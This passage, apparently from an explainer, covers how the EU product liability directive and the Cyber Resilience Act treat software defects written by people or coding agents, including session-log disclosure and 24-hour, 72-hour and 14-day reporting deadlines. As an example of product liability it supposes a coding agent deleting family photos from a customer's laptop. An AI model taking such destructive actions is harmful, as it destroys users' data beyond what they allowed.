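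This liability doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code. Suppose a company sells a heater that runs on Linux, and a software defect starts a fire. The company is liable to the owner whether its own programmer, a volunteer or an agent wrote the faulty line. The volunteer isn't liable under the directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

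Records still matter because a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include a session log. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The maker of a coding agent can be liable for the agent as a product, for instance if the agent deletes family photos from a customer's laptop. The maker's liability for faulty code in another company's heater is less clear, since the agent was a tool for making the heater's software and not a component of the heater. The directive wouldn't have covered the shop's lost delivery fees or a business's losses from the AWS interruption, because it doesn't compensate for purely financial losses. Claims for those losses depend on contracts and national law.

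The EU's Cyber Resilience Act concerns reporting. As adopted in 2024, it set September 11, 2026 as the start of manufacturers' reporting duties and December 11, 2027 for most of its other requirements. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must:

1. send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours;
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours;
3. send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy.

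Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. Individuals who contribute to an open-source project they aren't responsible for have no duty to report, while organizations that support such projects have a limited one. The duty doesn't depend on who or what wrote the code either, so a manufacturer can't delay its warning while it works out whether an employee or an agent introduced the vulnerability.
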